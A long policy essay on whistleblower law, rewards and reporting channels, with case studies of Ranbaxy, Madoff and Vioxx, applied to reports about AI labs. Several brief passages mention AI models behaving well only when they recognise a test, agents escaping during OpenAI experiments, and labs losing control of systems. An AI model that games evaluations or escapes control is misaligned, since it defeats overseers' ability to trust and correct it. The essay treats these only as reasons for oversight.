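Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Of the more than $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments that year, over $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits and over $5.7 billion involved health care. The department published these figures in January 2026 and will probably publish the 2026 figures early in 2027.

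Not all of this money has reached the government. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still under appeal, the largest being $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen. The group campaigns for whistleblowers, so it has no obvious reason to understate the total. Its *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* also celebrates $2.29 billion from suits that the government had declined to join. The Janssen suit was one of those, so the judgment against the company probably makes up most of that sum.

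### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam suits may not survive in their present form. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it had reported false diagnoses to get more money from Medicare. The government declined to join. In 2024 the defendants argued that qui tam suits are unconstitutional because they let a private person, the relator, use the President's power to enforce federal law. That September, a federal judge agreed in part. She held that a relator is in effect an officer of the United States, whom the President or another proper authority must appoint, and dismissed the case.

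On 1 September 2026, an appeals court reversed her ruling. *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Branch, 2026) explains that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator works on a single case, is paid once and only after winning, and has no successor. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the argument that relators are officers.

The appeals court sent the defendants' two other arguments back to the trial judge. One is that only the President and his subordinates may bring such cases. The other is that the President has too little control over relators to ensure they apply the law faithfully. Three justices have expressed doubts of this kind, and Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) expects the issue to reach the Supreme Court soon. Another challenge is pending in the Fifth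 Circuit, where two judges have urged their colleagues to reconsider the question. The Janssen case also raises it, but the appeals court there sent the parties to a mediator after hearing argument in March 2026.

The Justice Department defends the law, and its power to end cases like Jackson's helps by showing that the government keeps control of suits it did not start. If the challengers won anyway, employees could still take their evidence to the government, but they could no longer pursue a case themselves when the government did nothing.

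### Ranbaxy

Dinesh Thakur used both routes. In 2004 his manager at Ranbaxy asked him to check the data the company had sent to regulators around the world, and his team found invented results for many medicines. The manager took the findings to members of the board without success, then left the company. Thakur resigned in April 2005. That August he began writing to the FDA under a false name, and he later gave investigators internal documents and explained them.

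FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in February 2006, and the agency sent the company a warning letter that June. Federal agents searched Ranbaxy's New Jersey offices in February 2007, and Thakur filed his qui tam suit two months later. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 medicines from two of the company's Indian factories. In February 2009 the agency announced that the Paonta Sahib factory had falsified data, and it stopped reviewing applications that relied on the factory's results. On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, three for breaking drug-safety law and four for lying to the FDA. The company agreed to pay $500 million, of which $150 million was for criminal fines and forfeitures and $350 million was to settle civil claims, including Thakur's.

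The case succeeded, but slowly. Americans went on taking medicines from the suspect factories for three years after Thakur's first message. One reason was that the factories were far away, and the FDA usually warned foreign factories before inspections, which gave them time to tidy up.

### Madoff

Harry Markopolos sent his warnings about Bernard Madoff to the same agency that receives whistleblowers' tips, though he was not strictly a whistleblower because he never worked for Madoff. He was an analyst at a Boston investment firm whose managers wanted him to copy the strategy behind Madoff's remarkably steady profits. He concluded that nobody could earn such returns honestly. One reason was that Madoff claimed to protect his clients' money with stock-index options, and too few of these existed for a fund of that size.

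Markopolos sent his analysis to the SEC's Boston office in May 2000 and an expanded version in March 2001. In October 2005 he sent a much longer paper, in which he listed about 30 warning signs and argued that Madoff was very probably running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Madoff confessed in December 2008. By then his clients' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

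The SEC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, published an investigation of the failure in 2009. He counted six serious complaints about Madoff since 1992, including Markopolos's, and found that the agency had conducted two investigations and three examinations without uncovering the fraud. The Boston official who received Markopolos's first submission said he had forwarded it to New York, but the inspector general found no sign that he had. The New York office did receive the 2001 version and decided within a day not to investigate.

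The SEC's New York office opened an investigation after the 2005 submission. The inspector general found that the staff assigned to it were inexperienced and did not understand the evidence. They were sceptical of Markopolos partly because he was neither an employee nor an investor. They spent much of their effort on whether Madoff should have registered as an investment adviser, which was a far smaller matter. They caught Madoff contradicting himself and did not follow it up. In May 2006 he gave them the number of his account at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. A single inquiry there would have shown that the shares were missing, but the staff never made one. Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected them to check, and had thought he was finished.

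The inspector general found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had deliberately protected Madoff. This makes the case a more worrying precedent, because it is easier to guard against corruption than against officials who can't follow a technical argument. The SEC's later reforms included creating the Office of Market Intelligence, which now sorts the tips.

### What an agency needs to act on a report

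Thakur's report led to action because submitting invented test data to the FDA is a crime, and the agency has both the power to inspect factories and people who know what drug data should look like. In Madoff's case the SEC also had a clear rule and ample power to demand records, but it lacked staff who understood what Markopolos was telling them.

The gaps are different at an AI lab. The Commerce Department's testing centre has staff who could understand a report about a dangerous model, but it cannot force a lab to hand over evidence. The SEC and state prosecutors can demand documents, but they mostly employ lawyers and accountants. If a tester reports that a model behaves well only when it seems to recognise a test, a lawyer without technical help may find that as hard to judge as Markopolos's point about options.

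The evidence may also be harder to preserve. Ranbaxy's factories held paper records and samples that inspectors could compare with the company's applications. A model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next, and a lab can retrain or retire the model within weeks. An investigator who arrives a year later may have only the tester's logs, and the tester may not have been allowed to keep them.

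### Who can receive a report about an AI lab

SB 53 lets covered employees report to California's Attorney General, who can subpoena documents and sue. The lawsuit over OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face suggests that the office is willing to do so. The law protects a tester who warns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, but it gives the Attorney General no specific power to make the company remove that danger. California's Office of Emergency Services takes reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. It can pass them to other officials, but it can't inspect a lab.

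The EU comes closest to what the FDA had in the Ranbaxy case. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened its reporting tool on 24 November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. The office could do little with reports until 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office also employs technical specialists. It is less clear how far the AI Act covers experiments on unreleased models, such as those during which OpenAI's agents escaped.

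The SEC can act if a lab has deceived investors. It can refer other matters to a more suitable agency, but no federal agency has the powers needed to deal with a dangerous model. Congressional committees can hear about a danger even if it is lawful, and they can summon executives and demand documents, but they can't fine a company or order it to stop. Congress can change the law, but that wouldn't help with a test scheduled for next week.

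| Recipient | What it can act on | Can it demand evidence? | What it can do to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Breaches of SB 53 and other state laws | Yes | Sue for penalties or a court order |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | No | Pass the report to other officials |
| EU AI Office | Breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Yes | Restrict the model in the EU, or seek a fine |
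| SEC | Breaches of securities law | Yes | Seek penalties, repayment or a court order |
| Congress | Any subject on which it could legislate | Yes, through committees | Hold hearings and change the law |

None of these bodies appears to have published a count of the reports it has received about AI labs, so outsiders can't tell whether the labs' employees use these channels. The SEC lists its most common types of tip, such as market manipulation (28% in fiscal 2025) and fraudulent offerings (27%), and AI is not among them. California will probably be the first to publish a number, because SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an anonymised summary of covered employees' reports every year from 2027.

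### A plan for an AI whistleblower office

The table would be simpler if one office received all reports about AI. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) use past cases to try to work out how such an office should operate. They drew 30 whistleblowers at random from two public lists of well-known cases, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 items about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the likely motives. Where the record was incomplete, the paper gives a range whose lower figure counts only confirmed cases.

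The typical whistleblower in the sample was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at a large organisation. At least 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was still going on, and at least two-thirds reported it within a year of finding out. Half went first to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside it. Only 13% sought anonymity.

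At least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, 33% a grudge and 27% a financial motive, and many had more than one. The main deterrents were social pressure (47–77%), fear of retaliation (43–83%) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (40–83%). The fear of retaliation was reasonable, since 57–67% suffered it and four people received death threats. Speaking up damaged the careers of 43–57%, although 17–30% came out of it better off.

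Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
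6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise the programme through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by showing that the office is effective, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Set up an advice body to help people decide whether they have reasonable cause to report.

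They also suggest special visas for informants from other countries, partly because labs and chip factories are spread around the world.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only famous cases and, in their view, only successful ones. It therefore can't show what separates successful tips from failed ones, and it almost certainly understates how many people want anonymity, since anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. "Successful" is also a generous label, because the sample includes Markopolos, whose warnings achieved nothing until Madoff confessed. Some of the findings match research on less famous whistleblowers. Drug-industry relators also gave mostly moral motives in interviews, and a study of British whistleblowers found that they, too, moved from internal to external reporting.

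The recommendations go well beyond the evidence from the 30 cases. Only four of the whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence about what a reward would have done for the rest. Beri and Baker rely mainly on economic theory and other people's experiments for that point. The case for anonymity also rests more on common sense than on the data. The study shouldn't count as independent evidence for either proposal, though that doesn't make either one wrong.

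A bigger limitation is that the paper says much more about attracting tips than about what to do with them. The SEC had Markopolos's analysis for eight years. More staff would help, and Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. But the New York investigation of Madoff had staff and still failed, because they were the wrong people for it. An AI office would need people who can read a test log and repeat the experiment, and it would have to compete with the labs to hire them. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million.

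The office would also need rules to enforce, which is why Beri and Baker describe it as a way to make other AI regulation work better. The public advice body could start soonest, because it could answer questions about existing law before Congress passes anything. A tester in California who can't tell whether a danger meets SB 53's threshold now has to find a lawyer who knows a statute less than a year old.

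## Rewards for whistleblowers

Employees who report to an agency or a court can sometimes claim part of the money their report brings in. The main American programmes pay a percentage of what the wrongdoer pays, so the reward depends on the size of the penalty rather than on how much danger the report averted or what the employee lost by making it.

### The formulas

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects as a result of their tips, if the sanctions exceed $1 million. By the end of fiscal 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to the law firm Ashurst. The average was about $5 million per person, though a few very large awards raise that figure.

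Under the False Claims Act, a successful relator receives 15–25% of the recovery if the government joins the suit and 25–30% if it doesn't. The higher share compensates the relator for financing the case without the government's lawyers. Dinesh Thakur, who exposed Ranbaxy, received about $48.6 million in 2013, or 21% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement.

The table adds three other programmes. The figures for the American and Canadian ones come from *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2019), a survey of the research.

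| Programme | Share paid | Smallest case that qualifies | Cap on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 10–30% of sanctions collected | Over $1 million | None |
| False Claims Act | 15–30% of the recovery | No minimum | None |
| US Internal Revenue Service | 15–30% of the money collected | $2 million | None |
| Ontario Securities Commission | 5–15% of sanctions | C$1 million | C$5 million |
| UK tax authority (HMRC) | 15–30% of tax collected | £1.5 million | None stated |

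### What larger payments do

The best evidence on whether rewards produce more reports comes from two studies of the False Claims Act. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. They compared health care, where the government is a big customer and so employees can often bring qui tam suits, with other industries. Leaving out frauds that the companies' own managers or directors revealed, employees exposed 7 of 17 cases in health care (41%) and 19 of 135 elsewhere (14%). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was.

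A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it depends on seven employees. Health-care workers also differ from other workers in ways the study could not measure. For example, many belong to professions with their own ethical codes.

Dyck and colleagues also concluded that rewards had not produced more frivolous claims, but their evidence for this is weak. They counted lawsuits that courts dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, and found that these made up a smaller share of suits in health care. But these were shareholders' class actions, not suits that employees had filed for a reward. The sample included only 30 health-care suits, and the percentage printed for them (36.7%) doesn't match the counts in the same table, which imply about 43%.

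Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had far more data, covering 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. They studied three appeals-court rulings that each raised the likely payout in one part of the country, and compared the courts bound by each ruling with the others, before and after. A 1994 ruling stopped the government from vetoing settlements in suits it had not joined. A 2002 ruling let whistleblowers claim more than their first complaint had alleged, and a 2007 ruling allowed penalties far above the actual damage.

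Courts bound by the rulings received 6.9% more suits. Government investigations lasted 36.5% longer, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the information was more valuable. The share of suits that the government joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled by 3%.

The evidence that the number of suits rose is stronger than the evidence that their quality did. The 1994 ruling made any suit, good or bad, easier to settle by removing the government's veto. Dey and colleagues also suggest that it gave government lawyers a reason to join more suits, so that they could prevent collusive settlements. Some of the apparent improvement in quality may therefore be a side effect of the ruling. Still, there is no sign that the extra suits were mostly meritless, which critics of rewards had predicted.

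### Money and moral motives

A reward could also deter people who would report a danger out of conscience but don't want to look like bounty hunters. Economists call this crowding out, and it matters here because most relators say they came forward mainly for moral reasons.

Laboratory experiments on rewards give mixed results. Spagnolo and Nyreröd describe one by Butler and colleagues, in which rewards made participants substantially more likely to report an employer's misconduct. The effect was stronger when the public could see the harm and judge the whistleblower. In Breuer's experiment on tax evasion, larger rewards produced more reports. But the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, who put hypothetical cases to American employees, concluded in 2010 that a reward may be counterproductive when people already have a strong moral reason to report. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review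 by Wallmeier, which found that rewards increase reporting but that the evidence conflicts on whether they crowd out moral motivation.

The number of qui tam suits rose with the payouts, which suggests that large rewards attract more people than they repel. The data give less reason to think the same of small rewards. A few thousand dollars might make a safety researcher look mercenary without making much difference to their finances.

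### How large a reward should be

In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) uses an economic model to find the smallest reward that would deter companies from breaking the law. Suppose a company can gain $50 million from a violation that carries a $100 million penalty. The penalty deters it only if the chance of having to pay is at least one in two. If the penalty were $500 million, a chance of one in ten would be enough. When the penalty is small compared with the gain, more employees have to come forward, so the reward must be larger.

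Givati points out that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones, because the law usually sets lower penalties for them. But a percentage formula pays least where the penalty is smallest.

The reward should also rise with how much an employee stands to lose by reporting and with the chance that a true report fails. An employee who expects to lose $200,000 and has a one-in-four chance of success needs a reward above $800,000 to expect a net gain. Givati gives the example of young employees at a start-up, who may need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement because they have more of their careers to lose.

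Beri and Baker use Givati's work to argue that AI whistleblowers should receive more than 10–30% unless penalties are very high. They cite the model in *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), where the best reward does not rise steadily with what the whistleblower stands to lose. The 2017 model supports their argument better. Neither model can give a percentage for AI labs, because nobody has measured how often true reports about them succeed.

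### False tips, delay and other side effects

The most common objection is that rewards attract false tips. Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, since an agency can discard bad tips. If false tips often succeeded, companies would face penalties whether or not they obeyed the law, so they would have less reason to obey it. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which larger rewards work only with accurate courts and tougher punishment for fraudulent reports.

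Agency staff have to read false tips as well as true ones. Spagnolo and Nyreröd estimated that, up to 2018, each tip cost the SEC's whistleblower office at most about $2,300 in salaries, while the average tip brought in about $60,000 in sanctions. The estimate leaves out the investigators who worked on the cases, so the full cost was higher. A plausible but wrong report about a model could occupy an AI agency's few technical specialists for weeks.

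A whistleblower who brings a qui tam suit has to find a lawyer and pay for the case before receiving any money. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that this cost screens out weak claims. It probably also screens out some good ones, when the employee is poor or the law is untested.

A second worry is that employees will let a fraud grow so that their percentage is worth more. The False Claims Act discourages this by paying only the first person to sue, so an employee who waits may lose the award to a colleague. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay in reporting. These rules seem adequate for fraud, where the loss usually builds up gradually and the government can recover some of it later.

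Rewards set as a percentage of the penalty are less suited to AI safety. If a tip leads a lab to cancel a dangerous test, there may be no penalty and so no reward, whereas a tip sent after the model has escaped could be worth millions. Few safety researchers would wait for a disaster so they could be paid, but the formula gives them no financial reason to speak early.

Business groups also complain that rewards draw employees away from internal channels. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) proposes capping a relator's share at 10% if the relator did not first report inside the company. The institute is part of the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members are the likely defendants. A model by Iwasaki (2025) gives the complaint some support. As outside rewards grow in the model, internal reporting first becomes more common, then declines and eventually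 stops.

There is little evidence that American rewards are large enough to reduce internal reporting. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of relators who had first complained internally, and most SEC award winners had done so too. The SEC can pay more to people who used their company's own reporting system. It also treats a tip as filed on the date of the internal report if the employee contacts the agency within 120 days. This approach is better than the institute's cap because it doesn't penalise an employee whose boss is the problem.

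Designers of reward schemes also have to decide whether to pay people whose job is to find wrongdoing. The SEC generally excludes compliance officers and internal auditors because their companies already pay them to do this, but it makes exceptions, such as when 120 days have passed since they reported the problem internally. An AI programme that copied this rule without the exceptions would exclude the safety testers who know most about dangerous models.

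### Britain changes its mind

Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, rejected rewards for whistleblowers in 2014. Their staff had visited the American agencies the previous autumn, and one employee had worked at the SEC to study its programme. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) reported that no American agency had seen a significant increase in the number or quality of tips, and that only a handful of people had qualified for awards since 2010. The regulators also feared that rewards might encourage malicious reports, or lead traders to lure others into insider dealing to report them. They expected defence lawyers to attack any witness who stood to gain from a conviction. They also thought it wrong to pay well-off bankers large sums for doing what was arguably already their duty.

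The finding about tips is weak evidence because the SEC's programme was only about three years old at the time, and awards usually take longer than that. The agency received 3,238 tips in fiscal 2013 and about 15,000 in fiscal 2025, excluding those from the two most prolific senders. Rewards may not explain all of this growth, since reports to the FCA, which offered no rewards, also rose by 42% from 2012 to 2013.

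The FCA and PRA made another argument against rewards that has held up better. Fewer than 1% of British whistleblowing cases led to a fine, because regulators mostly used the information to supervise firms more closely. The two regulators concluded that rewards would give nothing to the vast majority of whistleblowers, who wanted better protection instead. The argument would apply at least as strongly to AI, where the best result of a warning is often that a company fixes the problem.

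British policy on rewards began to change with tax. HMRC, the tax authority, had long paid informants at its discretion. It paid them about £1 million in total in 2023/24, according to Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025). In November 2025 it published a scheme modelled on the American one. Under HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion*, someone whose information helps collect at least £1.5 million in tax could receive 15–30% of it. But payment is still discretionary and HMRC doesn't pay anonymous informants, so people who want a reward must give their names without knowing whether they will get one. HMRC also doesn't pay people whom the law already requires to disclose the information.

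The government may next extend rewards to fraud cases. On 12 October 2026 it opened a consultation on letting the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes major economic crime, reward people who report such crime. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026), people in any country could qualify. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *'Moral hazard'* that the consultation, which closes on 8 January 2027, also covers caps on rewards and whether to make false reports a crime.

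Some of the lawyers Ward-Brennan quotes repeat the objections of 2014, including the effect on juries. Others have changed their minds, and by late November white-collar crime specialists were calling the change "inevitable" (Hodge, 2026, *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*). The jury objection has merit but is not decisive, because prosecutors already rely on accomplices who testify in return for lighter sentences, and documents can support a paid witness as well as an unpaid one. The SFO scheme would cover economic crime, so it would do little for a Google DeepMind employee in London who was worried about a dangerous model.

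### What a tip about an AI lab would be worth

On money alone, a tip is worth filing if:

chance of success × reward share × penalty > expected loss

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab would certainly lose $2 million of equity by reporting a violation. That is slightly more than Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he left OpenAI. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing a median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, 44–57% of it in equity. At that rate, $2 million is six to eight years of equity.

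If we also assume that the tip has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty and that the engineer would receive 30% of it, the top of the American range, the penalty would have to exceed $2 million ÷ (0.10 × 0.30), or about $67 million.

| Penalty | Expected reward | Enough to cover a $2 million loss? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53 | $30,000 | No |
| $67 million | About $2 million | Just |
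| $90 million, what Two Sigma paid the SEC | $2.7 million | Yes |
| $150 million, or 3% of $5 billion in turnover | $4.5 million | Yes |

Even if the tip were certain to succeed, a reward of 30% of SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty would be only $300,000. The engineer would get nothing, because SB 53 has no reward programme. Adding one would not help much unless lawmakers also raised the penalty, because a lab that saves more than $1 million by breaking a rule still gains even if it is always caught. In Givati's model, no reward can deter a company in that position.

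The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover under the AI Act, which is enough to fund a large reward, but the Act gives whistleblowers no share of the fine. The EU Whistleblower Directive does not require member states to pay them either. The SEC does pay whistleblowers, but only for reporting breaches of securities law. An AI reward programme would need both a large penalty and a share for the whistleblower.

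If the engineer could report confidentially and had only a 20% chance of losing the equity, the expected loss would fall to $400,000 and the necessary penalty to about $13 million. In this example, confidentiality would encourage reporting as much as a fivefold increase in the fine. An engineer with a strong moral reason to report might also do so even if the expected loss exceeded the expected reward.

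A reward set as a percentage of a penalty can't cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law, because there is no penalty. Lawmakers could offer a fixed payment for such warnings or compensate engineers for equity they lose by speaking up. Officials would then have to decide how much a warning was worth, perhaps one about a disaster that never happened.

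## Speaking to legislators, the press and the public

Employees who warn about a danger that breaks no law may find that no agency can act on the warning. Some then go to legislators, who can change the law, or to journalists and the public, who can pressure the company. The law protects disclosures to some of these audiences much better than disclosures to others.

### Protected audiences

Most US whistleblower statutes list who can receive a protected disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley list includes federal agencies, supervisors, and members and committees of Congress. In 2007 two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, told a Seattle newspaper about weak controls over the company's accounting systems, and Boeing dismissed them. They argued that a news story was a way to get information to Congress and regulators. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2011 because reporters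 are not on the list.

Some statutes don't protect disclosures to Congress either, including section 1831j, the law for bank employees. Since a 2018 Supreme Court ruling, Dodd-Frank has protected only people who reported to the SEC before their employer retaliated.

Federal employees have much more freedom. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 generally lets them speak to anyone, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. This is why Teresa Chambers could get her job back after talking to the Washington Post. A 1912 law also guarantees their right to give information to Congress.

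British law protects workers in any industry who go to the press, on certain conditions. They must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. One of these must also apply:

- They have already told the employer or a regulator substantially the same thing.
- They reasonably expect retaliation if they do.
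- No regulator is responsible for the matter, and they reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy evidence.

A worker can skip this last set of conditions if the problem is "exceptionally serious". Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive protects public disclosure of a breach in any of three situations:

- The worker reported it to the authorities, and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in complex cases).
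- The worker has reasonable grounds to think that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for instance because the damage would be irreversible.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to think that going to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little, for instance because officials are colluding with the company.

Article 15 comes close to meeting the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, though it covers only breaches of EU law.

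| Law | Legislators | Press and public |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act, US federal employees | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for secrets |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, listed companies | Congress | No |
| Section 1831j, US banks | No | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes, in testimony to an official inquiry | No |
| California, SB 53 | Unclear, since the law says only "a federal authority" | No |
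| New York, section 740 | Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Congress | No |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Members of Parliament | On conditions |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Usually on the same conditions as the public | On conditions |

### David Graham and Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller used mainly for arthritis, in 1999. In November 2000 it published a trial in which patients on a high dose had five times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older drug. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The FDA did not change the label until April 2002, and it put the heart-attack risk under "Precautions" instead of "Warnings".

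David Graham was associate director for science in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety. His supervisors approved and the agency funded his study of the records of 1.39 million patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. By August 2004 he had found that high doses of Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death 3.7-fold compared with a rival drug, Celebrex. He concluded that doctors should not prescribe such doses.

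In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that FDA managers had pressed him to change the conclusions of his Vioxx study and threatened to stop him from presenting them at a conference. The head of the office that had approved Vioxx suggested that he change them because the FDA was not planning a warning. At a meeting in September, a senior manager called the study "a scientific rumor".

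Graham tried to resolve the dispute inside the FDA. In the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), he says he softened his wording because he feared the data would otherwise never "see the light of day". He complained to his supervisors. He thought nobody realistically expected help from the agency's ombudsman. He also submitted a paper for internal clearance. A leading journal had accepted it, but he was still waiting for clearance when he testified.

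Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, seven weeks before the hearing, because of results from another of its own trials. The public learned from Graham's testimony how much harm the drug might have done. He estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He thought 30–40% of these people had probably died, which would mean roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths.

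He got these figures by applying the risks in Merck's trials to the number of Americans who had taken the drug. The report on his Kaiser study estimated nearly 28,000 cases, which he called extremely conservative. The large gap between the estimates shows how much they depended on the method, though even the lower number of cases would be a disaster.

Senator Orrin Hatch asked whether a co-author's work as a paid consultant to lawyers suing Merck undermined the study. Graham replied that the co-author had consulted for Pfizer, which sold Celebrex, and that the study had safeguards against bias. FDA officials defended their record on drug safety the same day, according to HealthDay (2004). Mother Jones reported that three months later Graham's supervisor was discouraging him from presenting new research on similar painkillers.

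Graham also named five other drugs that he thought needed a serious review. Bextra left the US market in 2005 and Meridia in 2010, both over safety concerns. Crestor, a cholesterol drug on his list, became one of the most widely prescribed medicines in the country. That does not prove him wrong, since he had asked for reviews, but a public warning can also damage a good product.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order safety studies of drugs already on sale and to require label changes, which it previously had to negotiate. The same law addressed the problem of Graham's unpublished paper by letting FDA scientists submit an article to a journal, with a disclaimer, if a manager does not clear it within 30 days. In 2012 Congress protected federal employees who expose the censorship of research on serious dangers to public health. Congress did not create the independent drug-safety office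 that Graham wanted. His testimony was only one cause of these changes, since the withdrawal of such a popular drug would probably have led to some reform anyway.

Graham kept his job, and as a federal employee he had a legal right to speak to Congress. A Merck scientist with the same data would have been in a weaker position. Sarbanes-Oxley would have protected a report to a senator only if the scientist reasonably believed Merck was committing one of the kinds of fraud the law lists, such as deceiving shareholders.

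Gurkipal Singh of Stanford University, who testified alongside Graham, did not work for Merck, but the company still put pressure on him. When Merck did not give him the data he wanted, he added a slide to his lectures in which a man hiding under a blanket represented the missing data. He testified that a Merck executive then complained to his superiors, and that he was warned the executive could make his life very difficult. Stanford protested to Merck's chief executive, who stopped the threats. Betty Dong's university was not willing to defend her when Boots threatened her.

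### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, had been at Anthropic for four months when he announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. He called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake.

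Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS News. Others had already said much the same thing (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). One likely reason his posts spread further is that people still working at Anthropic agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon had also left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, so it was hard to accuse him of promoting the company's shares. He told Axios that he still held equity in OpenAI (*Scoop*, 2026).

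Other researchers were leaving too. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He wants companies to report near-misses as well as incidents, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let independent assessors check their safety frameworks against minimum standards.

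Members of Congress responded quickly. The reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by lab staff and included Republicans such as Senator Ted Cruz, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members calling for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch", a special session of Congress and a select committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

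None of this had become law by early December. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more working days before the November elections. Cruz said he was preparing a bill with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but Thune had been working on it since before Coxon resigned.

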